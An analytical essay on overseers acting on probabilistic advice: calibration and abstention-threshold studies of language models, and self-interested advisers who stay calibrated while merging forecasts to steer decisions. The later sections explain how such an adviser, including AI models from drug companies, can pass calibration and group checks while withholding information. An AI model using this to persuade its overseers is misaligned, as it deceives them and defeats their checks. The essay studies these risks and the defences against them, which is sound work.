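A designer may know that an overseer waits until the risk shown is 31% before acting, when they should act at 17%, and be unable to persuade them to change. In theory, the designer could improve the overseer's decisions by multiplying the displayed odds by 2.2, so that a 17% risk appears as 31% and the overseer acts when they should. The displayed number would be false, though, unlike the repaired AI's numbers in the card game, which were observed frequencies.

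The shift would harm a second reader who uses probabilities correctly and has a threshold of 25%. This reader would start taking precautions when the true risk was only 13%, because the number shown would be 25%. At a true risk of 15%, they would spend 0.25 of the potential loss to avoid an expected loss of 0.15. Shifting probabilities helps only people who misread them by the right amount. Unshifted probabilities can serve users with different stakes, as the European rain forecasts did. Even people with identical costs may need different shifts. In the salting experiment, the 20 participants who named a percentage all had the same costs, but their answers had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

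Readers may also notice the shift. LeClerc cites evidence that people "decode" forecasts when they think forecasters have exaggerated the risk or mixed its severity into the probability. If the first overseer learns that "31%" means 17%, they will respond to it as they used to respond to 17%, and the designer will have gained nothing. Further exaggeration would only give the overseer a reason to discount the forecasts more heavily.

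Readers can also take decoding too far. A Weather Channel viewer who learned that "20%" meant about 5% might divide every forecast by four, and so read a same-day "40%", which was roughly correct, as 10%. Someone who has learned this habit from one adviser may also apply it to another who is honest.

The experiments with altered displays provide little evidence about this danger. Vodrahalli and colleagues never told participants during the task whether their answers or the advice had been right, so participants could not discover that the advice was less accurate than it looked. They also didn't study how people adapt over time. An overseer who works with the same AI adviser for months and sees some of the outcomes is much more likely to notice. Telling the overseer about the shift would be more honest but would also make the shift easier to undo.

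A designer can also leave the probability unchanged and display a recommendation beside it. The designer bases the recommendation on the overseer's stakes, and anyone with different stakes still has an accurate probability. In LeClerc's third experiment, participants who saw both the chance of freezing and the computer's recommendation had expected costs of $1,034 to $1,054 a night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. No group saw the probability without the recommendation, so the experiment can't establish how much of the difference came from the recommendation.

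Showing a percentage with the recommendation didn't solve the problem of low probabilities. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, the computer always recommended salting, but participants who saw both the recommendation and the percentage still left the roads unsalted 60% of the time. In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the 17% rule to one group that saw only recommendations, and their decisions were not significantly better than those of people who had no recommendations.

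## Language models told what a wrong answer costs

An overseer who misreads probabilities could leave the decision to the adviser. If the adviser is a language model, the overseer could tell it how bad a mistake would be and ask it to answer only when answering is worth the risk. This works if the model's confidence is accurate and the model compares it with the right threshold. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on exam-style questions that a model may answer or decline.

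### When a model should answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has probability c of being right, giving it earns c − λ(1 − c) points on average. This is at least zero when

c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

This is the cost-loss rule, with abstention as the precaution and a wrong answer as the event. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, the model should abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 1/(1 + λ). For a penalty of 20, the threshold is 1/21, the same as for an overseer who loses 1 by checking needlessly and 20 by missing a harmful action.

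Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating confidence thresholds in test questions. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. They considered penalties based on real harms impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An overseer with one application can estimate that harm more easily.

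Abstaining can also have a drawback, since someone else may then have to do the work. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives each question its own penalty L for a wrong answer and subtracts a fixed amount R when a model refuses a question that has an answer. The threshold for answering such a question falls to (L − R)/(1 + L). With L = 20 and R = 1, the model should answer when its confidence is above about 90%, instead of about 95%.

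### Ten models and rising penalties

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a test called RiskEval. The researchers gave ten models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek, questions from the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The instructions stated the points for each outcome, with penalties of up to 100, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence. The models could also reply "ABSTAIN", but they were never told the confidence threshold for abstaining.

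The models' average stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. That is reasonable, because a penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right. But how often the models abstained hardly changed either, and they still answered almost everything when they should have answered only if they were at least 91% or 99% confident. Also telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

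Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, keeping only answers whose stated confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). The table gives three of their results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Utility is the average number of points divided by 1 + λ, so a wrong answer scores close to −1, a correct answer at most 0.09 and an abstention 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Utility of the model's own choices | Utility with the rule applied |
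|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |

### Wrong numbers and wrong choices

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam don't support the first part of that conclusion, because all ten models were very poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.47 and 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 85% confident on average, but if it was overconfident throughout, only about 12% of its answers were right.

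Applying the rule helped all ten models, but they all still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. With calibrated confidence, the rule can't do worse than that on average, so the models' stated confidence must have been wrong, and their choices also didn't follow from it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, applying the rule raised utility by about 0.31, and errors in its stated confidence account for at least the remaining 0.46 shortfall from zero.

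GPT-5 nano stated fairly low confidence, so few of its answers would have reached 91%, and the rule would have made it abstain on almost everything. Its score of −0.004 therefore isn't evidence that it could pick out its correct answers. An overseer could avoid large losses just as well by not using the model.

The easier benchmarks separate the two faults more clearly. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.089, but at penalties of 10 or more its choices agreed with the rule in only 16% of cases. Enforcing the rule raised its utility from −0.181 to 0.007, so its main fault was in its choices. On GSM8K, Gemma 3n's choices agreed with the rule in 98% of cases, and enforcing the rule raised its utility only from −0.106 to −0.099. Its main fault was in its stated confidence, which averaged almost 100% although it was right only about 85% of the time.

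When the penalty for a wrong answer is high, even a small error in a model's confidence can lead to a loss. Suppose the penalty is 100 points and a model is right on 97% of the answers to which it assigns 99% confidence. Its calibration error on these answers is only 2 percentage points, but it loses an average of about 2 points per answer.

Understated confidence has the opposite effect. GPT-5 nano answered about 97% of GSM8K questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 81%. Averaged over all penalties, the rule lowered its utility from 0.434 to 0.425 by discarding correct answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found the same pattern in models that were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction based on easy questions could therefore worsen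 overconfidence on hard ones.

### How well calibrated newer models are

The models in RiskEval date from 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

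Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so not every model is overconfident.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues present this as a sign of poor calibration, but a calibrated model can score just as badly if it lacks resolution. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% scores 0.24. But a calibrated model can't score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did, was certainly miscalibrated.

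The researchers also report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wasn't the best calibrated. Its Brier score equals Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, so this comparison is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge. The wide range of scores among the other models is better evidence.

### Whether confidence guides abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (March 2026) reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that GPT-4o uses its confidence when deciding whether to abstain. They first asked it 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They adjusted this probability using a correction fitted on other questions, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.046. They then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth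 option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the difficulty or subject of the questions did.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers added or subtracted the pattern of internal activity that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones in an open model, Gemma 3 27B. The model's abstention rate ranged from 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence.

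Finally, they told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. According to their fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of 46%, when GPT-4o should have been willing to answer at any threshold up to 80%. At a threshold of 91%, the formula implies that GPT-4o would abstain more often than not even if it were completely confident.

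*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of these questions even when the threshold was 10%. The most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that followed the instruction would never have abstained.

These results don't contradict RiskEval, because the prompts differed. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold outright, told the model to estimate its confidence before deciding, and described abstaining as asking a perfectly informed model for advice. RiskEval stated only the points and left the models to work out the threshold. Wording also mattered within the Kumaran study. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained under the instructions used for GPT-4o until the threshold was very high, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

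In a November 2026 study, Moon tested the effect of wording directly. The main tests used 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of their training. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", average abstention rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. An evaluator who saw only the high abstention rate might have concluded that the models followed the threshold.

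Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate their confidence. The threshold still barely affected whether they gave the answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold in this test, but their abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 percentage points. A model that can compare two stated numbers evidently won't necessarily compare its own confidence with a threshold.

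More capable models seem to respond better, though not well enough. Moon cites a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

Models can also be too ready to hand over a decision. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven models that could consult an expert in exchange for a score deduction. All seven did so even when a correct expert answer would score less than a wrong answer of their own, a choice that no level of confidence could justify. Changes in wording altered the models' decisions in this study too.

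### Training a model to follow the threshold

Researchers have also tried to train the missing behaviour into models. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave each training question a randomly chosen threshold and set the penalty in the reward to match. The model's refusals still didn't depend on the threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a step in the training method. The model answers each question several times, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and this step leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a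 standard deviation of 5, so they also become 1 and −1, and the difference between the penalties disappears.

Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues therefore removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate training and make it unstable, so the researchers gradually reduced the rewards until a correct answer earned 1 − p and a wrong one lost p, where p is the requested threshold. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns q − p on average, so the model should still answer only when q is above p.

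The trained model with 4 billion parameters did abstain more often when the threshold was higher. Across eight benchmarks, it abstained on about 19% of questions when p was 10% and 49% when p was 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested. The shortfall was larger on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge. Even a 30-billion-parameter version fell short of the requested accuracy there by an average of 37 percentage points, and it scored worse than if it had always abstained.

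He and colleagues define success as an accuracy of at least p among the answers given, which is a weaker condition than following the rule. A model could meet a 90% target by giving 80 answers that are each 99% likely to be right and 20 that are each 60% likely. The average is 91%, so an overseer who checked only the overall accuracy wouldn't notice that, with the matching penalty of 9, each of the 20 weaker answers loses 3 points on average.

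Other attempts have been less successful. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared several ways of training Qwen3-14B on a modest budget and found no consistent benefit from making the reward depend on the requested threshold. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on examples with two thresholds. At a 75% threshold, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%. If an overseer relied on this model to abstain, a seemingly harmless change to the instructions could make it answer instead.

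### Recalibration without more usable answers

Recalibration can correct a model's stated confidence, but it can't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Grimbly (2026) showed this in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, using questions in 16 African languages and English. Grimbly calculated what share of the African-language questions each of seven open models could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its own error rate in English. The average was only 7.6%.

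Grimbly then recalibrated each model separately for each language. ECE, the usual measure of calibration, fell from 0.43 to about 0.05 in the African languages. But the models could still answer only 7.5% of the questions set aside for testing at the English error rate.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence for half of its answers and 80% for the other half, but only 40% of the first half and 35% of the second are right. Recalibration changes the stated confidences to 40% and 35%, and ECE falls from 0.475 to zero. An overseer who can tolerate errors in 20% of cases still can't use either half. Grimbly's method changes the confidence levels but not their order, so the most confident tenth of the answers contains the same mistakes as before.

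The order was poor to begin with. The AUC was 0.60 in the African languages, compared with 0.82 in English and 0.5 for chance. The models were also only about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, so even a perfect order would have let them answer just 51% of the questions at the English error rate.

Recalibration still helps an overseer who takes the numbers at face value. In the example, an overseer with an 80% threshold would accept every answer before recalibration and none afterwards. This prevents a loss, but it doesn't raise the potential value of the answers.

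Getting more usable answers requires confidence scores that better rank right answers above wrong ones. Terven and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-14B to judge whether a proposed answer was right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, recalibrating the original model's confidence improved its Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left its AUC, which measures this ranking, at 0.779. The trained judge raised the AUC to 0.852. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the share of questions answered rose from 20% to 31%, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23% to 14.5%.

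The gain only partly carried over to another set of questions, NQ-Open. The judge, which had been calibrated only on TriviaQA, scored better there than the original model's recalibrated confidence but slightly worse than always abstaining.

### Who should apply the threshold

The overseer should ask the model only for its answer and a probability, then apply the threshold themselves or have a simple program do it. A program can easily compare the probability with the threshold, and the wording of the instructions doesn't affect that comparison. The overseer can also change the threshold when the stakes change, or use different thresholds for different actions, without retraining the model.

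In Moon's experiments, a program that used recalibrated confidence with a threshold of 50% released answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those were right. The same models answered only 7% when told to reply with an answer or "I abstain", and scored lower overall. At 75% and 90%, the two methods earned about the same number of points per question. But when Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the program released too many answers at the 75% threshold and did worse than always abstaining. An overseer therefore needs past outcomes from the same kind of cases.

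The best argument for leaving the threshold to the model comes from He and colleagues. They compared their trained models with models that stated a confidence, and applied the threshold to that confidence afterwards. The external threshold scored higher with 4 billion parameters, but the trained model scored higher with 30 billion. When the two larger models answered the same share of questions, they made about the same proportion of errors, so neither was clearly better at identifying its correct answers. But the trained model could become more selective when the overseer asked for high reliability.

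The difficulty arose partly because the other model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. A scale with no value between 90% and 100% is of little use to an overseer who needs 95% confidence. This is a reason to obtain finer probabilities, for example from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible replies, as Kumaran and Grimbly did.

Letting the model choose whether to answer also makes its faults harder to find. If it abstains and gives no probability, the overseer can't tell whether its confidence was low or it applied the wrong threshold. A record of answers, probabilities and outcomes lets the overseer measure calibration and ordering separately from that choice.

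It is also safer to leave the stakes out when asking a model for a probability. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o a threshold, the probabilities it assigned to the options already reflected that threshold. An overseer who compared those probabilities with the same threshold would count the stakes twice.

The overseer should pause any command with more than a 5% risk of harm. The model would estimate the risk, and a program would correct the estimate using past outcomes, log it, and pause the command if the corrected estimate was above 5%. The overseer wouldn't have to decide each time whether a 16% risk was high enough to act on.

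## A calibrated adviser with interests of its own

Correcting an adviser's probabilities against past outcomes protects the overseer from miscalibrated probabilities, but not from an adviser who gives calibrated ones while choosing how much information to put into them. An adviser who earns commission when a client buys an asset or takes out a loan has a reason to withhold information that might put the client off.

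In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2026, first version 2024), Jain and Perchet worked out how much such an adviser can gain. In their model, an expert who knows the true probabilities gives a forecast every day and cares which action the decision maker takes. The decision maker has only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, and calculates its expected calibration error (ECE) each day. If the error is within a set margin, the decision maker takes the new forecast at face value and chooses the best action for it. Otherwise, the decision maker ignores the forecast and the expert incurs a penalty.

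The margin has to be wide at first, because even an honest forecaster can look miscalibrated on a short record, but it shrinks towards zero as the record grows. The penalty is so large that the expert can't gain by failing the test, even occasionally.

### Three rain forecasters

Jain and Perchet illustrate the test with a place where each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, so the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. They compare three forecasters over the same ten days, with a margin of 0.1. The Brier scores and the last column follow from their data.

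| Forecasts used | Passes the test | Brier score | Days on which the likelier outcome happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (truthful) | yes | 0.16 | 8 of 10 |
| 60% and 40% (blurred) | yes | 0.24 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% and 0% (exaggerated) | no | 0.20 | 8 of 10 |

The blurred forecaster knows the true probabilities but mixes up some of the days. In the long run, this forecaster can say 60% on two-thirds of the 80% days and one-third of the 20% days, and 40% on all the others. It rains on 60% of the "60%" days, because 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%. The exaggerating forecaster is not calibrated, because it rains on only four of the five "100%" days.

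Someone who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would do better with the exaggerated forecasts, which fail the calibration test, than with the blurred ones, which pass it. The exaggerated forecasts also have a better Brier score. The calibration test penalises misstated probabilities but not lost information.

Jain and Perchet prove that calibration permits only this kind of merging, provided the process has stable long-run frequencies. The expert can merge truthful forecasts in any proportions, as long as each merged forecast equals the average of the true probabilities merged into it. Economists call the result a mean-preserving contraction. In the rain example, the expert can move forecasts towards the base rate of 50%, but can't regularly state anything above 80% or below 20%.

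### Persuading a judge

Economists had already worked out how much someone can gain by controlling another person's information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the standard model. A sender chooses in advance how to produce evidence and must report the result honestly. The receiver knows the sender's method, draws the correct conclusion and acts in their own interest.

In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. After a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only those 30%. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent, which is 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even though the judge knows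 that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

This investigation does not help the judge. The judge correctly acquits 40% of defendants and correctly convicts 30%, so 70% of the verdicts are right, the same share as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

Jain and Perchet's main result is that an informed forecaster facing the calibration test can do exactly as well, in the long run, as a sender in Bayesian persuasion with the same information. Unlike the prosecutor, who had to commit to an investigation that the judge fully understood, the forecaster makes no commitment, and the decision maker doesn't need to know anything about the forecaster's method. The test has the same effect as a commitment because it keeps each forecast equal to the average of the probabilities behind it.

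Foster and Vohra showed that an expert who knows nothing about the event can also pass the test, but such an expert generally has less to gain, because profiting from merging cases requires knowing which are which. Jain and Perchet show that in a setting like the rain example, an uninformed expert can secure roughly the payoff from always stating the base rate.

### The broker's reports

An invented example shows how merging can affect someone who trusts the reports. A broker brings loan applications to a lender and earns a commission on each one the lender approves. A default costs the lender 1 and declining an application costs 0.05 in lost business, so the lender approves whenever the risk of default is at most 5%. Eighty percent of the applications carry a 2% risk and the rest carry a 30% risk, but only the broker can tell which are which.

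A truthful broker reports 2% for safe loans and 30% for risky ones. The lender approves the safe loans and declines the risky ones, which costs 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.026 per application.

A broker who wants more approvals can report 5% for all the safe loans and for 48% of the risky ones. Those risky loans make up 9.6% of all applications. The "5%" group is then 89.6% of applications, and its default rate is

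(0.8 × 0.02 + 0.096 × 0.30) / 0.896 = 0.05.

The broker reports 30% for the remaining risky loans, which is also correct. Both reports are perfectly calibrated.

| | Truthful broker | Merging broker | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2% and 30% | 5% and 30% | – |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | – |
| Applications approved | 80% | 89.6% | none |
| Lender's expense | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without advice, the lender would know only the base rate of 7.6% and would decline every application, at a cost of 0.05 per application. With the merging broker, it approves nearly nine applications in ten at the same cost, so the broker keeps the entire benefit of the information.

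The lender gains nothing from the advice because it has only two options and the broker always prefers the same one. Like the judge, it is exactly indifferent between its options whenever it does what the adviser wants, so it would do just as well by declining. If risky loans made up only 10% of applications, the base rate would be 4.8%, and the broker could report 4.8% for every loan. The lender would approve them all, as it would have done without a broker.

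Some advisers do best by merging their forecasts only partly. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that forecasts whether a market will be in a high or low state. Truthful forecasts of the high state would be 5% and 95%. The platform gains reputation from precise forecasts, but vague ones keep users on the site longer as they look for more information. For suitable weights on these two aims, the calibrated forecasts that serve it best are 15% and 85%. It produces them by giving the forecast on the wrong side of 50% on one day in nine. A user who invests whenever the forecast is above 50% would then be right 85% of the time instead of 95%.

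### No regret, and a loss all the same

Jain and Perchet defend trusting calibrated forecasts by proving that a decision maker who does so has no regret, meaning that for each forecast, no single action would have done better over all the days with that forecast. The lender has no regret in this sense, because approving and declining both cost 0.05 on average for loans reported at 5%, and declining is clearly right for loans reported at 30%.

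The lender still pays 0.024 more per application than it would with a truthful broker. Regret compares the lender's decisions only with other ways of using the same reports, and leaves out the reports the broker could have given instead. Swap regret and calibration decision loss make the same kind of comparison, so both are zero here.

The broker can gain just as much under decision calibration as under full calibration, and no more. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* proves that a sender can turn any perfectly decision-calibrated set of forecasts into a fully calibrated one without losing anything. In the loan example, decision calibration requires the average stated risk of approved loans to equal their default rate. The lender approves only loans with a stated risk of 5% or less, so at most 5% of approved loans can default, and the merging broker already reaches that limit.

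The same paper also makes this kind of persuasion easier to carry out. In Bayesian persuasion, both sides know how common each kind of case is, which is unrealistic when every case has hundreds of recorded features. The paper gives a method for learning from past data which decision-calibrated forecasts favour the sender most, and the number of past cases it needs doesn't depend on how many kinds of case there are. With a single receiver, the sender does almost as well as one who knows all the probabilities and chooses from the same class of forecasts.

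The researchers have benevolent uses in mind, such as a government agency forecasting farming conditions in a way that leads farmers to plant a wider variety of crops, or an electricity company forecasting strain on the grid so that households save energy. Food supplies and the grid could benefit, but a farmer may still earn less than with the sharpest available forecast, and can't tell this from the forecast's calibration.

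A decision maker who ignores the stated probabilities and learns from experience isn't safe either. Jain and Perchet consider someone who, after each forecast, mostly takes the action that has worked best after that forecast. The expert can always do at least as well against this person as against the calibration test, and sometimes better. In their example, the expert uses two forecasts honestly for the first half of the game and then swaps them. The decision maker is misled by the old record for most of the second half, and the expert's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5.

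### When the test allows small errors

No real test can require perfect calibration. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies an adviser whose ECE must stay within some limit and whose audience still takes its forecasts at face value. When the adviser's payoff depends only on the forecast, its best strategy is to understate low probabilities, overstate high ones, and report those in between accurately.

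The broker profits by understating risk. If the lender tolerates an ECE of 0.01, the broker can report 5% for 68% of the risky loans instead of 48%, which raises the lender's expense to 0.060, higher than it would be with no advice. If the lender tolerates an ECE of 0.026, which would look excellent in most evaluations, the broker can report 5% for every application and have them all approved.

A short record gives the broker some room to misreport, even if the lender wants to allow none. After 1,000 loans reported at a 5% risk of default, the observed default rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the lender could easily miss a true rate of 6%.

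In one of Feng and Tang's examples, however, a somewhat larger allowance leaves the decision maker better off than perfect calibration would, because it changes which forecasts the adviser prefers to give. In the broker's simpler case, the allowance only hurts the lender.

### Measuring what the reports reveal

One reply is to measure resolution as well as calibration. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) argue for judging experts by the Brier score because anyone can achieve good calibration. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) measures a forecaster's skill by the part of the score left after removing calibration error.

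Merging lowers the broker's resolution from 0.0125 to 0.0058 and raises the Brier score from 0.058 to 0.064. But the lender sees only the merging broker's figures, which are better than those of someone who always states the base rate (resolution zero, Brier score 0.070). An honest broker who couldn't tell 48% of the risky loans from the safe ones would produce the same record. Measuring resolution therefore wouldn't catch the broker unless the lender knew how well a competent broker should be able to tell risky loans from safe ones.

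Foster and Hart's method, which recalibrates each forecast using the outcomes of earlier forecasts of the same value, doesn't help with this. The broker's labels are already right, so the method would leave them almost unchanged.

The lender can learn more by measuring its own expense. If the reports save it nothing compared with having no advice, they are worthless to it, whether the broker is dishonest or merely ignorant. It is also suspicious that 90% of the reports are exactly at the lender's threshold. The broker could hide this by reporting some safe loans truthfully at 2%, but would then have fewer safe loans to dilute the risky ones. Reporting half of the safe loans truthfully would reduce approvals from 89.6% to 84.8%.

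### Checking groups the lender can see

Another reply is to require calibration within groups of applicants that the lender can recognise, which is a form of multicalibration. Suppose the lender can see who has missed a payment before. This applies to 10% of the safe applicants and half of the risky ones. If the broker chose which risky loans to disguise without regard to missed payments, the "5%" loans would default at different rates in the two groups:

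| | Default rate of "5%" loans if the broker ignores the groups | Risky loans that a careful broker disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| No missed payment | 3.75% | 86.4% |

The check would catch this broker, and the lender could reduce its expense to 0.040 by declining the "5%" loans to applicants who had missed a payment.

But a broker who knew about the check could choose the shares in the last column instead. The "5%" loans would then default at a rate of 5% in both groups. The broker would get as many approvals as before, and the lender's expense would return to 0.050.

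Calibration within groups guarantees that the broker can't make the lender worse off than if it had used the group information alone. That guarantee doesn't help the lender in this example, because even applicants with no missed payments have an average risk of 5.4%, and the lender would decline them without advice. Groups that separated the risks more sharply would let the broker hide less. If they separated the risks completely, the broker could hide nothing, but the lender wouldn't need a broker. Feng and Tang expect that they could extend their analysis to advisers who must satisfy multicalibration, but leave this for future work.

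### Paying for accuracy

An adviser who cares only about a proper score does best by reporting honestly, but the broker also cares about the commission. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies this problem with the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

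Suppose the lender fines the broker according to the Brier score, with a fine of s for a forecast that is completely wrong. Reporting 5% instead of 30% for a risky loan raises the expected fine by s × 0.25², or 0.0625s. The broker will report honestly only if this increase is at least as large as the commission, so s must be at least 16 times the commission.

Lies about loans close to the threshold are harder to deter. If the true risk is 6%, reporting 5% adds only 0.0001s to the expected fine, so s would have to be 10,000 times the commission to deter the lie. These lies are also the least harmful, because approving a 6% loan costs the lender only 0.01 more than declining it.

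Boutilier's solution is to subtract from the adviser's pay whatever the adviser gains from the decision, and add a proper score. For the broker, this means cancelling the commission and paying for accuracy. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The lender has to know what the broker stands to gain, including any favours from borrowers. If it knows each possible gain to within δ, the broker can gain at most 2δ by lying. The broker may also refuse these terms without extra pay.

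A properly designed payment would therefore stop the broker from merging, but it wouldn't reveal merging that had already happened. An ordinary proper score added to a large commission might do neither.

The lender could also keep its threshold secret. Boutilier notes that this reduces the temptation to misreport but doesn't remove it, since the adviser can still guess. In the loan example, the lender would do better to announce a stricter threshold and keep to it. If it approved only loans reported at 3% or less, the broker could disguise just 15% of the risky loans, and the lender's expense would fall to 0.033. If it set the threshold below 2%, no loan would qualify. A stricter threshold would be hard to keep to, because a calibrated report of 4% would be worth accepting whenever one came.

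This is an exception to the rule that C/L is the best threshold for calibrated advice. That rule treats the reports as fixed, but the broker's reports depend on how the lender uses them.

### Asking someone else

The most reliable way to catch the broker is to compare its forecasts with those of an independent forecaster. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposed a test called cross-calibration, which checks how often the event happens for each combination of forecasts. If one expert repeatedly gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment when another gives 30%, how often unemployment rises in those periods can't match both forecasts, so at least one expert fails the test.

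They prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities passes this test whatever the others do, and that a forecaster who doesn't know them will almost always fail when tested alongside one who does. The theorem concerns ignorant forecasters. The broker is well informed, but the comparison works on the broker for the same reason.

Suppose a second forecaster knows the risks and reports them truthfully. In 1,000 applications, the broker will put about 96 loans at 5% that the second forecaster puts at 30%. The broker's figure implies about five defaults among these loans, but about 29 will default. The lender will see these defaults because it approved the loans.

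A lender with a second forecaster this good could do without the broker, but it doesn't need to pay for a second opinion on every loan. If it checked 200 applications at random, it would find about 19 disagreements, and about six of those loans would default instead of one. A less informed forecaster would be much less useful. One who knew only about missed payments would add nothing to the group check, which a careful broker can pass.

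A second broker could expose the first even if both worked on commission. If they disguised different sets of risky loans, 30% of the loans they disagreed on would default. They would avoid exposure only if they disguised the same loans.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider when several self-interested advisers can replace an honest one. They imagine a doctor who consults AI models from different drug companies, each model favouring its own company's drugs. The biases cancel out, so the average of the models' interests matches the doctor's. More generally, they require that some weighted combination of the advisers' interests come close to the user's. If an honest adviser could lead the user to the best decision, then these competing advisers also do so once each has settled on its best strategy given the others'.

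Two brokers on commission don't meet this condition, because any combination of their interests still favours approval. A broker and an insurer who pays for defaults do meet it, because the broker's gain from each approval and the insurer's loss from each default can be weighted to add up exactly to the lender's own interest. The guarantee assumes that the lender knows how each adviser decides what to say and responds in the best way. The lender needs to know far less to run a calibration test.

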